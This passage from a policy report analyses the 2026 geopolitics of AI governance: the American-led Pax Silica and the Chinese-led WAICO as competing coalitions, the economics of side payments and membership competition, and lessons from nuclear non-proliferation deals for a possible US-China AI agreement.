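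It isn't clear that the June suspension has had this effect. Politicians can call for independence much faster than their countries can build chips or frontier models. On 25 June, while the two models were still unavailable, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at an event for Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition. Signing required little of them, but it suggests they hadn't given up on American AI. In July the UAE accepted terms that tied its AI companies even more closely to the United States.

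The suspension may matter more for the kind of payment governments ask for next. A country with its own chips and a downloaded open-source model could have kept working through June, while one that had only rented access to Fable 5 could not. Governments that fear dependence will therefore prefer hardware on their own territory, which is the hardest kind of compute for the payer to take back and the easiest for the recipient to use in ways the agreement forbids.

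## What happens when rival powers offer competing memberships?

A government worried about depending on American technology can look for another supplier, and since July 2026 it has also been able to join a Chinese-led AI organisation. When two powers recruit the same jurisdictions, a government's outside option when it considers one offer includes the other offer.

### What a second payer does to the price

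In the six-jurisdiction example, an offer of $4 billion a year per jurisdiction attracted A, B, C and D, for a total of $16 billion a year. Suppose a rival power offers $2 billion a year to any jurisdiction that joins its coalition, which has no rules on AI, and no jurisdiction may join both. A, B and C still do at least as well under the first offer. D would only break even under it, so D joins the rival. The first coalition's members then account for 6% of the risk instead of 15%.

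To win D back, the first payer has to offer everyone $6 billion, which brings the bill to $24 billion, 50% more for the same members and the same rules. The rival may then raise its own offer, and the bidding ends only when one side decides the members aren't worth the price.

The payer could instead ask less of D, which would stay for $4 billion if the rules cost it $2 billion rather than $4 billion. A payer with plenty of money has no reason to weaken a rule that is worth more to it than it costs the members, whether or not it has a rival. But competition is likely to weaken the rules if the payer can't afford to offer more. It may also weaken them if the payer wants a member mainly for a reason other than the rules, such as keeping the member's minerals away from the rival. Such a payer would accept D without inspections rather than lose it.

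Foreign aid provides some evidence about competition between rival powers. *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning 2004) found that aid to sub-Saharan Africa had a small positive effect on democracy in the last years of the Cold War and afterwards, but none in the decade before. Dunning's explanation is that Western donors couldn't credibly threaten to abandon a government that might turn to the Soviet Union. *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez 2017) found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans when an African country also received Chinese aid. Neither result proves that competition was the cause, and much else changed in Africa when the Cold War ended.

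Competition also gives jurisdictions a reason to wait. The rules would cost D as much as the $4 billion it is offered, so it loses nothing by holding out for a second bidder. C would gain $2 billion a year by joining at once. But if the price rises to $6 billion after one year and early members are stuck with the old price, C can wait and make up the lost $2 billion in the following year.

The price rises in this example only because nobody may join both coalitions. If joint membership were allowed, D could accept $4 billion from the first payer and $2 billion from the rival, and the first payer would keep all four members at the old price. Banning joint membership therefore costs the first payer $8 billion a year if it wants to keep D. The ban might still be worthwhile if joint members would pass technology to the rival.

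### What Pax Silica offers

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and equipment that AI needs. The first seven countries to sign its declaration were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of them joined as a result of a summit in June.

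*The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects and that the United States encourages them to coordinate their export controls. None of this is legally binding.

Little money is on offer so far. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, or about $10 million for each of the other members if they shared it equally. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, could not establish from public records how much of this the government had spent, if any. The department also proposed spending up to $50 million on a system for tracking sensitive cargo, starting in Panama.

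Access to American chips is probably the more valuable benefit, but membership doesn't guarantee it. The UAE negotiated its chip agreement separately. Singapore was one of the first seven signatories, yet the November 2026 American rule on renting out computing added licence requirements for chips going there.

A larger group of 35 governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement at the June summit. The statement requires even less, since signing it means agreeing with the United States on a "common purpose" and a pro-growth approach to AI. Stanciuc describes the agreement as symbolic.

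### What the Chinese organisation offers

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A month later it had 38 members, according to the South China Morning Post, cited in Stanciuc (2026), *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

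WAICO is formally the more serious commitment. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xiang, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation with its own headquarters. But the duties Xiang reports are very general. Members should respect the UN Charter, cooperate, and help make AI beneficial, safe and fair. It would be hard to tell whether a government had broken such a promise, so a binding agreement on these terms may constrain members no more than a non-binding one.

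The main benefit is help with developing AI. At the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping promoted China's role in giving developing countries fair access to training and other "capacity building", the German broadcaster DW reported. Many governments want this help. Tanner and colleagues note that in the more than 1,500 written submissions officials collected before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

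It's less clear how much of this help depends on joining. Outsiders can already download open-weight Chinese models at very little cost, and a country that left WAICO to satisfy the United States wouldn't lose access to them.

### Who joined which

The table below compares some of the members. The compute shares are Epoch AI's estimates of what each country has acquired since 2022, and the other entries are only rough descriptions.

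| Jurisdictions | Coalition | AI compute | Role in the chip industry | Minerals | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pax Silica | About 72% of the world total | Designs the leading AI chips | Relies on many imports | High |
| Japan, South Korea, Netherlands, Germany | Pax Silica | Modest | Memory, materials, lithography machines and optics | Few | High |
| Britain, Israel, Singapore | Pax Silica | Modest | Chip design, some manufacturing | Few | High |
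| UAE, Qatar | Pax Silica | Growing, especially in the UAE | Buyers and investors | Few | High |
| Australia, Chile, Argentina | Pax Silica | Small | Minor | Lithium, and copper in Chile | Middle or high |
| India, Philippines | Pax Silica | Small for their populations | Design work in India, assembly and testing | Nickel in the Philippines | Middle |
| Kazakhstan | Both | Small | Minor | Uranium and several minerals used in chips | Middle |
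| China | WAICO | About 10% of the world total | Makes its own, mostly weaker chips | Refines most of the world's rare earths | Near the line between middle and high |
| Brazil, Indonesia | WAICO | Small | Minor | Niobium in Brazil, nickel in Indonesia | Middle |
| Russia | WAICO | Small | Minor | Palladium and nickel | High |
| Laos, Pakistan | WAICO | Very small | Hardly any | Some | Middle |

Each founder has most of the compute in its own coalition, so recruiting others adds relatively little.

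New members matter more for the supply chain, which is Pax Silica's stated purpose. The Netherlands has the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Australia and Chile have minerals that the United States would prefer not to buy from China. By that standard, the offer attracted several jurisdictions whose membership could make a large difference.

But existing alliances explain much of the pattern. Japan, South Korea and Britain were American allies long before Pax Silica, and the United States was unlikely to invite Russia, Belarus or Cuba, all founding members of WAICO. About three-quarters of Pax Silica's members in June were rich countries. WAICO's founders included ten African and twelve Asian nations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

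Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is the most important jurisdiction that isn't fully in either group. It endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* mentions criticism of the decision to leave out Canada and Mexico. France, home to the model developer Mistral, takes part only through the EU. Saudi Arabia has chip deals with the United States but wasn't among Pax Silica's 24 signatories in June.

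### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, and the State Department celebrated it as the first member from Central Asia. In July, Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO. No other country is known to have joined both.

Joining both was a sensible choice for Kazakhstan as long as both sides allowed it, because neither membership required much and each offered a chance of investment. It was awkward for the United States, which wanted Kazakhstan as a member in large part for its minerals. China had already restricted mineral exports during its tariff dispute with the United States, and Pax Silica was supposed to provide suppliers that China could not influence.

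On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the version of the report in Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), the department planned to warn them that the United States would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's. Officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

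China's government replied that forcing countries to choose sides would hold back global progress and serve nobody's interests, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

There appears to be no public record of whether the State Department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when it would go out or whether the text would change first. The department declined to comment. So the episode doesn't show how governments respond to a real ultimatum. WAICO's growth to 38 members isn't evidence that the threat failed, since newspapers reported that figure just days after the draft leaked.

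The draft would rule out joint membership but would not increase what Pax Silica pays. A country that expected more from China would then leave Pax Silica, unless it feared losing something else, such as American chips. The threat of expulsion is also least believable where it matters most. Expelling Kazakhstan, for example, would weaken the United States' claim on the minerals it was trying to secure.

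Officials avoided naming China in the draft and objected instead to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that this wording is broad enough to cover a joint project between Europe, Japan and South Korea that had nothing to do with China. A threat aimed at one country could therefore discourage several others from building an alternative to both suppliers.

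### Two warnings about dependence

The American and Chinese governments make similar arguments. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said at the Hudson Institute that opponents were using supply chains for political coercion and that "dependency is being used as a leash". He also said that American-led systems should become the global default.

Xi argued in Shanghai that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo performance by one country. China's government said in a July position paper that every country had the right to choose its own path in digital technology. After a later Pax Silica meeting, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the United States of building an exclusive circle and said that shutting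 out China would raise costs and slow innovation.

Each government has a point about the other. China has used its control of minerals to coerce other countries, and the United States cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June without warning. But Helberg's remedy would make other countries more dependent on the United States, just as relying on Chinese models and training would make them more dependent on China.

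France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, according to Brookings, which treats the disagreement as a sign of how divided Europe is. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June anyway. In its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it said that international cooperation would contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty. The Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid is more pessimistic. Its analysis, *Pax Silica*, argues that Europe has less bargaining power because it lacks a unified chip industry policy, even though it has the world's most important lithography company.

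In the Philippines, people have objected to the investment that came with membership. The government agreed to develop an industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, covering about 3,000 football fields. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that more than 70 organisations formed a network against the plan and tens of thousands of people have protested. Opponents say the hub could strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day.

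A side payment can itself make joining less attractive on balance. For example, a finance ministry may welcome an industrial hub that nearby residents see as a burden. A payer that negotiates only with the ministry could underestimate how much the country needs in return for joining, or how likely a later government is to withdraw.

### Who signed when Pax Silica asked for more?

On 15 November 2026, some members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on which kinds of technology and infrastructure needed protection and committed to protecting them together. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the text also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies against unwanted access to sensitive technology. Five working groups are supposed to put these commitments into practice.

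The United States had nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The State Department's list and the photograph caption in Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, both include these nine and the United States. News reports seem to differ on whether there were eight partners or nine, probably because Indian headlines such as Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mention India separately and then count the other eight.

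The members that joined Pax Silica first were much more likely to sign.

| When they joined Pax Silica | Members | Signed on 15 November |
|---|---|---|
| At the launch in December 2025 | 7 | 7 |
| Between the launch and the June summit | 7 | 3 |
| As a result of the June summit | 10 | 0 |

This is consistent with adverse selection, because as the coalition grew, it may have attracted members that wanted the benefits of a loose declaration but not the obligations of a stricter one. The totals also fit this explanation, since 35 governments signed the symbolic statement, about 25 signed the original declaration and ten signed the most demanding text.

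But there are more ordinary explanations. The signing took place at a "Founders Retreat", so the newer members may not have been invited, or may not have had time to get approval at home. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days. If they have, the total is now 13, and two of the ten June members are among them.

Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Norway and Finland were all absent. Kazakhstan may have wanted to keep its ties with China, and the Philippines may have wanted to avoid more protests, but neither reason applied to Norway or Finland.

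A signature also doesn't prove that a member gave up much. Japan and Britain already restricted exports of sensitive technology, so the declaration may have been easy for them to follow, like the easy music a school orchestra plays in Downs and colleagues' analogy. A more informative test is whether the UAE or India now refuses a profitable sale that it would have allowed before.

The San Francisco signatories want to stop others from stealing or blocking their technology, and one of the working groups will promote "pro-innovation" policies. A government could honour the whole declaration and still let developers train dangerous models.

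### Keeping two suppliers

Political scientists call Kazakhstan's approach hedging. *The Essence of Hedging* (Kuik 2008) compares how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. Both sought economic gains from China while taking precautions against its power, and neither committed fully to one side.

Hedging is more attractive when suppliers are unreliable. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of cutting a country off in a given year. A country that depends on one of them has a 10% chance of losing all access, while one that can run its services on either has a 1% chance, if the two risks are independent. They may not be, because a crisis between the United States and China could easily lead both to impose restrictions at once. A country that hedges also has to pay for two sets of systems and train people to use them.

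Brookings recommends a partial version for Europe, Japan and South Korea. They would work within Pax Silica on supply chains and build some of their own capacity in other areas, especially robotics and industrial AI. They have bargaining power because American companies rely on their memory chips, materials and machines.

But even under this recommendation, their independence would be limited. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would remain exposed to American export controls. Brookings expects that the United States might respond to a joint effort by attaching conditions to chip licences or pressuring security partners. A country that hedges could therefore face retaliation even if it doesn't join WAICO.

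China may also become a less dependable alternative. ChinaTechNews reported in August that the Chinese government was considering limits on overseas access to Chinese models. On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

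The proposal is narrower than a general ban. It exempts technology that is already public, simplifies licensing for open-source exports, and doesn't cover people abroad who use Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse.

However, it would cover the overseas deployment of restricted models. A government that only wants its officials to use a Chinese chatbot would notice little difference, but one that wants to run China's newest closed models on its own machines, so that no foreign supplier can switch them off, might need China's permission first.

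## Can a payment bring in the states that most want the technology?

Countries that buy AI from abroad can choose between American and Chinese suppliers. The United States and China are much harder to persuade with payments, because they already have or make the compute that attracts other countries, and under a safety agreement they would have to limit something they badly want. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear weapons for more than fifty years.

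### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

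*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a treaty that simply stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. Other countries objected that it gave them nothing for accepting a permanent disadvantage. The superpowers then added the promise of technology, partly because some of these countries were dangerous, having been on a 1958 American list of those able to build a bomb within ten years.

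The offer may not have been a real inducement at first. Swango (2014), whom Stafford and Trager cite as a critic, argues that the United States hadn't committed to helping members and was willing to help some countries outside the treaty. India, for example, had a Canadian reactor with no international inspections, and used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. After that, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, which made staying out less attractive.

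More than 190 countries have joined the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and then tested a weapon. The offer of reactors therefore failed with the states that most wanted the bomb. India got much of the reward without joining. In 2008 the main suppliers agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology after it promised to let inspectors into some of its reactors, and it kept its weapons.

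### Did peaceful help spread weapons?

Payment in nuclear technology, like payment in chips, can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that recipients were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them. This was true even of help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

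*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that IAEA member states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if the agency itself gave them help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and handling spent fuel.

Selection could explain some of this, because governments that secretly want a bomb have an extra reason to ask for civilian help.

But in other cases the help clearly mattered. Iraq was a member of the NPT when it began a secret weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that it had a weapon design and about 36 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, more than the IAEA thinks a bomb requires. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the uranium as fuel for research reactors. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

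Other researchers think the danger is smaller. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) argues that an energy programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation can seriously hamper the growth of a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

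Part of the disagreement arises because Fuhrmann's results concern the aid itself, while Miller's argument depends on what donors can do after giving it. An agreement that pays in chips would need to preserve donors' ability to act, by making sure that the recipient keeps depending on new supplies and can't easily hide how it uses the chips it already has.

### Did the treaty restrain anyone?

The low number of nuclear-armed states doesn't prove that the treaty worked. As with Article VIII of the IMF's treaty, many governments may have joined because they were already willing to comply.

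*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 6 of 13 earlier statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other 7 had mixed results or found no significant relationship. It also describes the most careful attempt to account for selection, in which Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) matched members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join.

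In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. The treaty seems to have made a large difference. A factor missing from the data could reverse that result, but Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that it would have to be quite strong.

A government's desire for a bomb could be such a factor, however, because the government has strong reason to hide it from its neighbours, and so from researchers. CSIS suggests that the treaty's true effect may be impossible to identify.

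Inspections provide more direct evidence of restraint. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, no country has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test. This suggests that membership was at least inconvenient for a government that wanted a bomb, though it didn't stop North Korea from building one.

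The treaty probably restrained some governments that were undecided or whose successors had different plans. An AI treaty that did the same would also be useful, but this effect is weak evidence about whether the United States or China would join one.

### Ukraine's weapons

A few governments have accepted payment to give up a nuclear capability they already had. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine couldn't have used the weapons immediately, but it might eventually have taken control of them.

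In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would provide fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations, and the United States would give at least $175 million to help with disarmament. Ukraine and Russia were to make their exchange in stages, so if either had stopped, the other would have lost only part of what it had been promised. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads while Russia delivered fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

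Ukraine joined the NPT in December 1994. On the same day, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The buy-out was completed in 1996, when the last warheads left Ukraine.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine says that Russia broke the memorandum. Russian officials have replied that the change of government in Kyiv in 2014 was a coup, and that Russia had only promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The text doesn't support the second claim, since it also rules out other uses of force. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money, but they had never promised to fight for it.

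Nobody knows whether keeping the warheads would have prevented the invasion. Ukraine received the fuel while it still had warheads to withhold, but the promise about its borders had to last for decades after it had given up that bargaining power. A government that stopped frontier AI development in return for promises about its future security would also risk having them broken once it had given up its leverage.

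### North Korea's reactors

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, after inspectors caught it doing undeclared work with plutonium. It suspended the withdrawal just before it was due to take effect. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford treats both this episode and the final withdrawal in 2003 as responses to the exposure of North Korean violations.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, a group led by the United States, South Korea and Japan was to build it two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003. The United States would also arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was ready.

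The freeze lasted eight years, with inspectors present. But the new reactors fell far behind schedule, and workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002. In October American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January and tested its first weapon in 2006.

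The United States blamed North Korea for cheating. North Korea blamed the United States for delays in delivering the reactors and oil, for being slow to improve relations, and for threatening it, especially after President George W. Bush included it in an "axis of evil". The secret enrichment seriously violated the purpose of the deal. But the United States had also fallen behind on its commitments, so North Korea had less to lose by cheating than it would have had with two working reactors.

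Even a deal that later collapses can have high additionality while it lasts. Without the freeze, North Korea could have made plutonium for many more weapons in those eight years.

The timing of the deal also fits a theory in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) that a state is most likely to accept a nonproliferation deal either early, when its weapons programme is rudimentary, or late, when others think it is close to success. A late deal is credible because breaking it would lead to immediate conflict. In 1994 the United States had considered bombing Yongbyon. No state could threaten the United States or China in this way without risking nuclear war, so a deal between them would need a different kind of enforcement.

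### Sharing knowledge so that a rival stops

Stafford and Trager model a deal that two players enforce themselves. One player leads the other by *G* discoveries in a technology race. In each period, each player decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research produces a useful AI discovery with probability *ν*, and with probability *φ* it causes an accident that lowers each player's payoff by *λ*.

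Each discovery also has a probability *θ* of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner receives *τ* in every period and the loser receives −*κ*.

An ordinary discovery is worth *α* per period. The leader gets all of this while only it has the discovery, but once both have it, each gets *α*/2. Passing on a discovery therefore permanently transfers *α*/2 per period from the leader to the laggard.

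Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing and never cooperate again. The deal holds only if it meets this condition for both players:

value of keeping the deal ≥ value of breaking it

Each state will join only if the agreement leaves it at least as well off as racing would, which is a participation constraint. Under the agreement, the laggard gets ordinary AI without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about the laggard's accidents or about losing the race.

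A wider gap makes the laggard more willing to take the deal, because it has less chance of winning, but gives the leader less reason to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing.

They call this the Goldilocks effect. It depends on the benefits of ordinary AI being moderate. If the benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being paid. If the benefits are very large, no size of gap works.

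Surprisingly, higher stakes can help a deal succeed. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period. If Stafford and Trager reduce this to 1, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader is no longer afraid enough of losing to share anything.

### Why not pay in cash?

The leader could keep its discoveries to itself and pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the gap would then grow until the laggard was too far behind to race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will return to the race before it is too late, and a leader that expects the laggard to return will stop paying even earlier, so the deal can unravel before it begins.

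Ukraine's experience after giving up its nuclear weapons shows why a laggard might worry that the leader will break its promise. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

Stafford and Trager find that in some cases only cash works, and in others only sharing the technology does. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. If both governments expect transformative AI within a few years, they have less time to benefit from cooperating and more reason to cheat.

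A deal can work without perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. For some parameter values it would cheat, so the leader never offers the deal. But if transformative AI is distant or accidents would do a lot of damage, the laggard may prefer free technology to a secret project, even though the leader can't check for one.

### When sharing makes a race more dangerous

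Sharing can't cause accidents in this model, because the leader has already tested everything it passes on. The model also assumes that ordinary AI knowledge doesn't make the laggard better at research, beyond narrowing the gap. Real AI knowledge fits the model less well, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a military one.

Helping a rival catch up can also make it less careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Sharing enough to close the gap could therefore remove the laggard's reason for caution.

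Another danger is that the deal will collapse. Suppose a laggard would give up if it fell five discoveries behind. If the leader shares enough to hold the gap at three, the laggard is still able to compete, and the race will be closer if the deal fails than if the leader had never made it. The arrangement can't avoid this risk, since the leader keeps its promise only because the laggard could return to the race.

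The United States and China are hard to place in the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. China may therefore be too close to accept second place. But it has only about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, which could make it doubt that it would win a long race.

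The American government also doesn't own most of the knowledge it would have to share. It would need to persuade or force private companies to give their discoveries to Chinese competitors.

### What could the two powers offer each other?

The simplest offer is reciprocal restraint, in which each side slows down because the other does. Suppose restraint costs each country $60 billion a year, and the other country's restraint is worth $80 billion a year to it. Each would gain $20 billion a year without either paying the other.

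Each would also be tempted to cheat. A country that secretly continued its programme would save $60 billion a year until the other found out and resumed its own. After that, it would lose $20 billion a year compared with cooperation. If detection took a year, the cheater would stay ahead for another three years. If it took three months, the advantage would be gone nine months later. But even quick detection might come too late if a few months of cheating were enough to win a lasting lead.

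There is some precedent for restraint without payment. Stafford and Trager point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to about 6,000 each. Each could still destroy the other afterwards, so neither gave up much security. A country that stopped short of transformative AI might give up much more.

Market access is easier to deliver and withdraw than most payments. The United States and China could lower tariffs in stages as inspectors confirmed that each was complying. But both also use tariffs in disputes unrelated to AI, so China would have little reason to accept inspections in exchange for a tariff cut that the next trade dispute might reverse. The United States has similar reasons to doubt Chinese promises about minerals.

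For China, relaxed export controls could be worth far more than lower tariffs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that stockpiles of advanced chips soon become obsolete. The United States could therefore supply chips in instalments and stop if China broke the rules. In return, China could relax its controls on minerals, so each side would get something it can't easily produce itself.

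Besides adding to the risk, the chips may be worth less to China than American officials expect. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip soon after the United States allowed its sale. China is trying to become self-sufficient in chips, so it probably won't give up much for a supply it plans to replace.

Shared safety research is the least controversial option but probably the weakest inducement. The United States and China each benefit if the other's systems are less likely to cause an accident, so each has a reason to share basic safety methods without getting anything in return. That makes a threat to withhold them not very credible. Joint research could still make an agreement easier by helping the two governments agree on what is dangerous and how to test for it.

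The two governments could also promise each other a share of the gains from later systems, for example through a fund or joint ownership of a laboratory. This might appeal to a country that expects to lose the race, but nobody could make the winner pay once it had much more powerful AI than anyone else. A joint laboratory would protect the loser better than a promise of money if both sides had working copies of the models, though either side might then take its copy and leave.

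None of these offers is likely to be enough if a government thinks winning would be safe and decisive. Information about the risks could therefore do more to bring in the United States or China than a larger payment would.

### How three proposals treat the leading powers

Scher and colleagues start with the two countries that are hardest to recruit, the United States and China, which would lead a coalition that bans training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². Inspectors would have to monitor any group of more than about 16 H100 chips. The two countries would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

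The proposal offers neither country a large side payment. It assumes that each fears superintelligence (AI better than humans at all cognitive tasks) enough to stop if it can see that the other has stopped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

Other countries would get inducements such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and eventually action to disrupt their projects. This could plausibly recruit most outsiders, because the two countries together control most of the compute and have great influence. But the plan depends on the first two members, whom the coalition can't pressure in the same way.

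The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose requires less at the start. Developers could continue development above the compute threshold as long as auditors found the risks acceptable. If the auditors didn't, a network of national AI safety institutes would have the authority to pause development.

A treaty that requires a pause only if auditors order one could be much easier to join for a government that doubts the danger. If a pause would cost it $100 billion and it thinks there is a 10% chance of one, the expected cost is $10 billion. Sceptical and pessimistic governments could sign the same treaty because they expect different things from it. But if the auditors do order a pause, the sceptical government faces the full $100 billion cost and has a strong reason to leave.

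The treaty would also need auditors whom both powers trust. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed existing safety institutes in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the proposal most like the NPT. Only countries with approved rules on frontier AI could import large numbers of advanced chips. The agreement would need active support from only the few countries that dominate the chip supply chain. Belfield expects China would probably stay out because of its hostile relationship with the United States, Chinese objections to the export controls and American fears of espionage.

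China could qualify for chips later if it accepted the rules and inspectors could confirm that it had, which is more than the present controls offer it. Until then, the agreement's offer of chips would mainly affect which of the countries that need imported chips join. Belfield expects complaints that the agreement would divide the world into countries allowed a dangerous technology and countries denied it, as the NPT did. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent new conditions on chips they can already buy.

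The three proposals therefore rely on different motives. Scher and colleagues rely on shared fear, Scholefield and colleagues on agreement about evidence, and Belfield on dependence. Dependence is the easiest of these to create with a payment, but it works least well on China and not at all on the United States.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI safety but have put little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

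President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to China's account of the meeting, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

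By contrast, when President Biden met Xi in November 2024, both governments said in their written accounts that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a much narrower commitment, and probably an easy one, since neither government wanted to let a machine make that decision.

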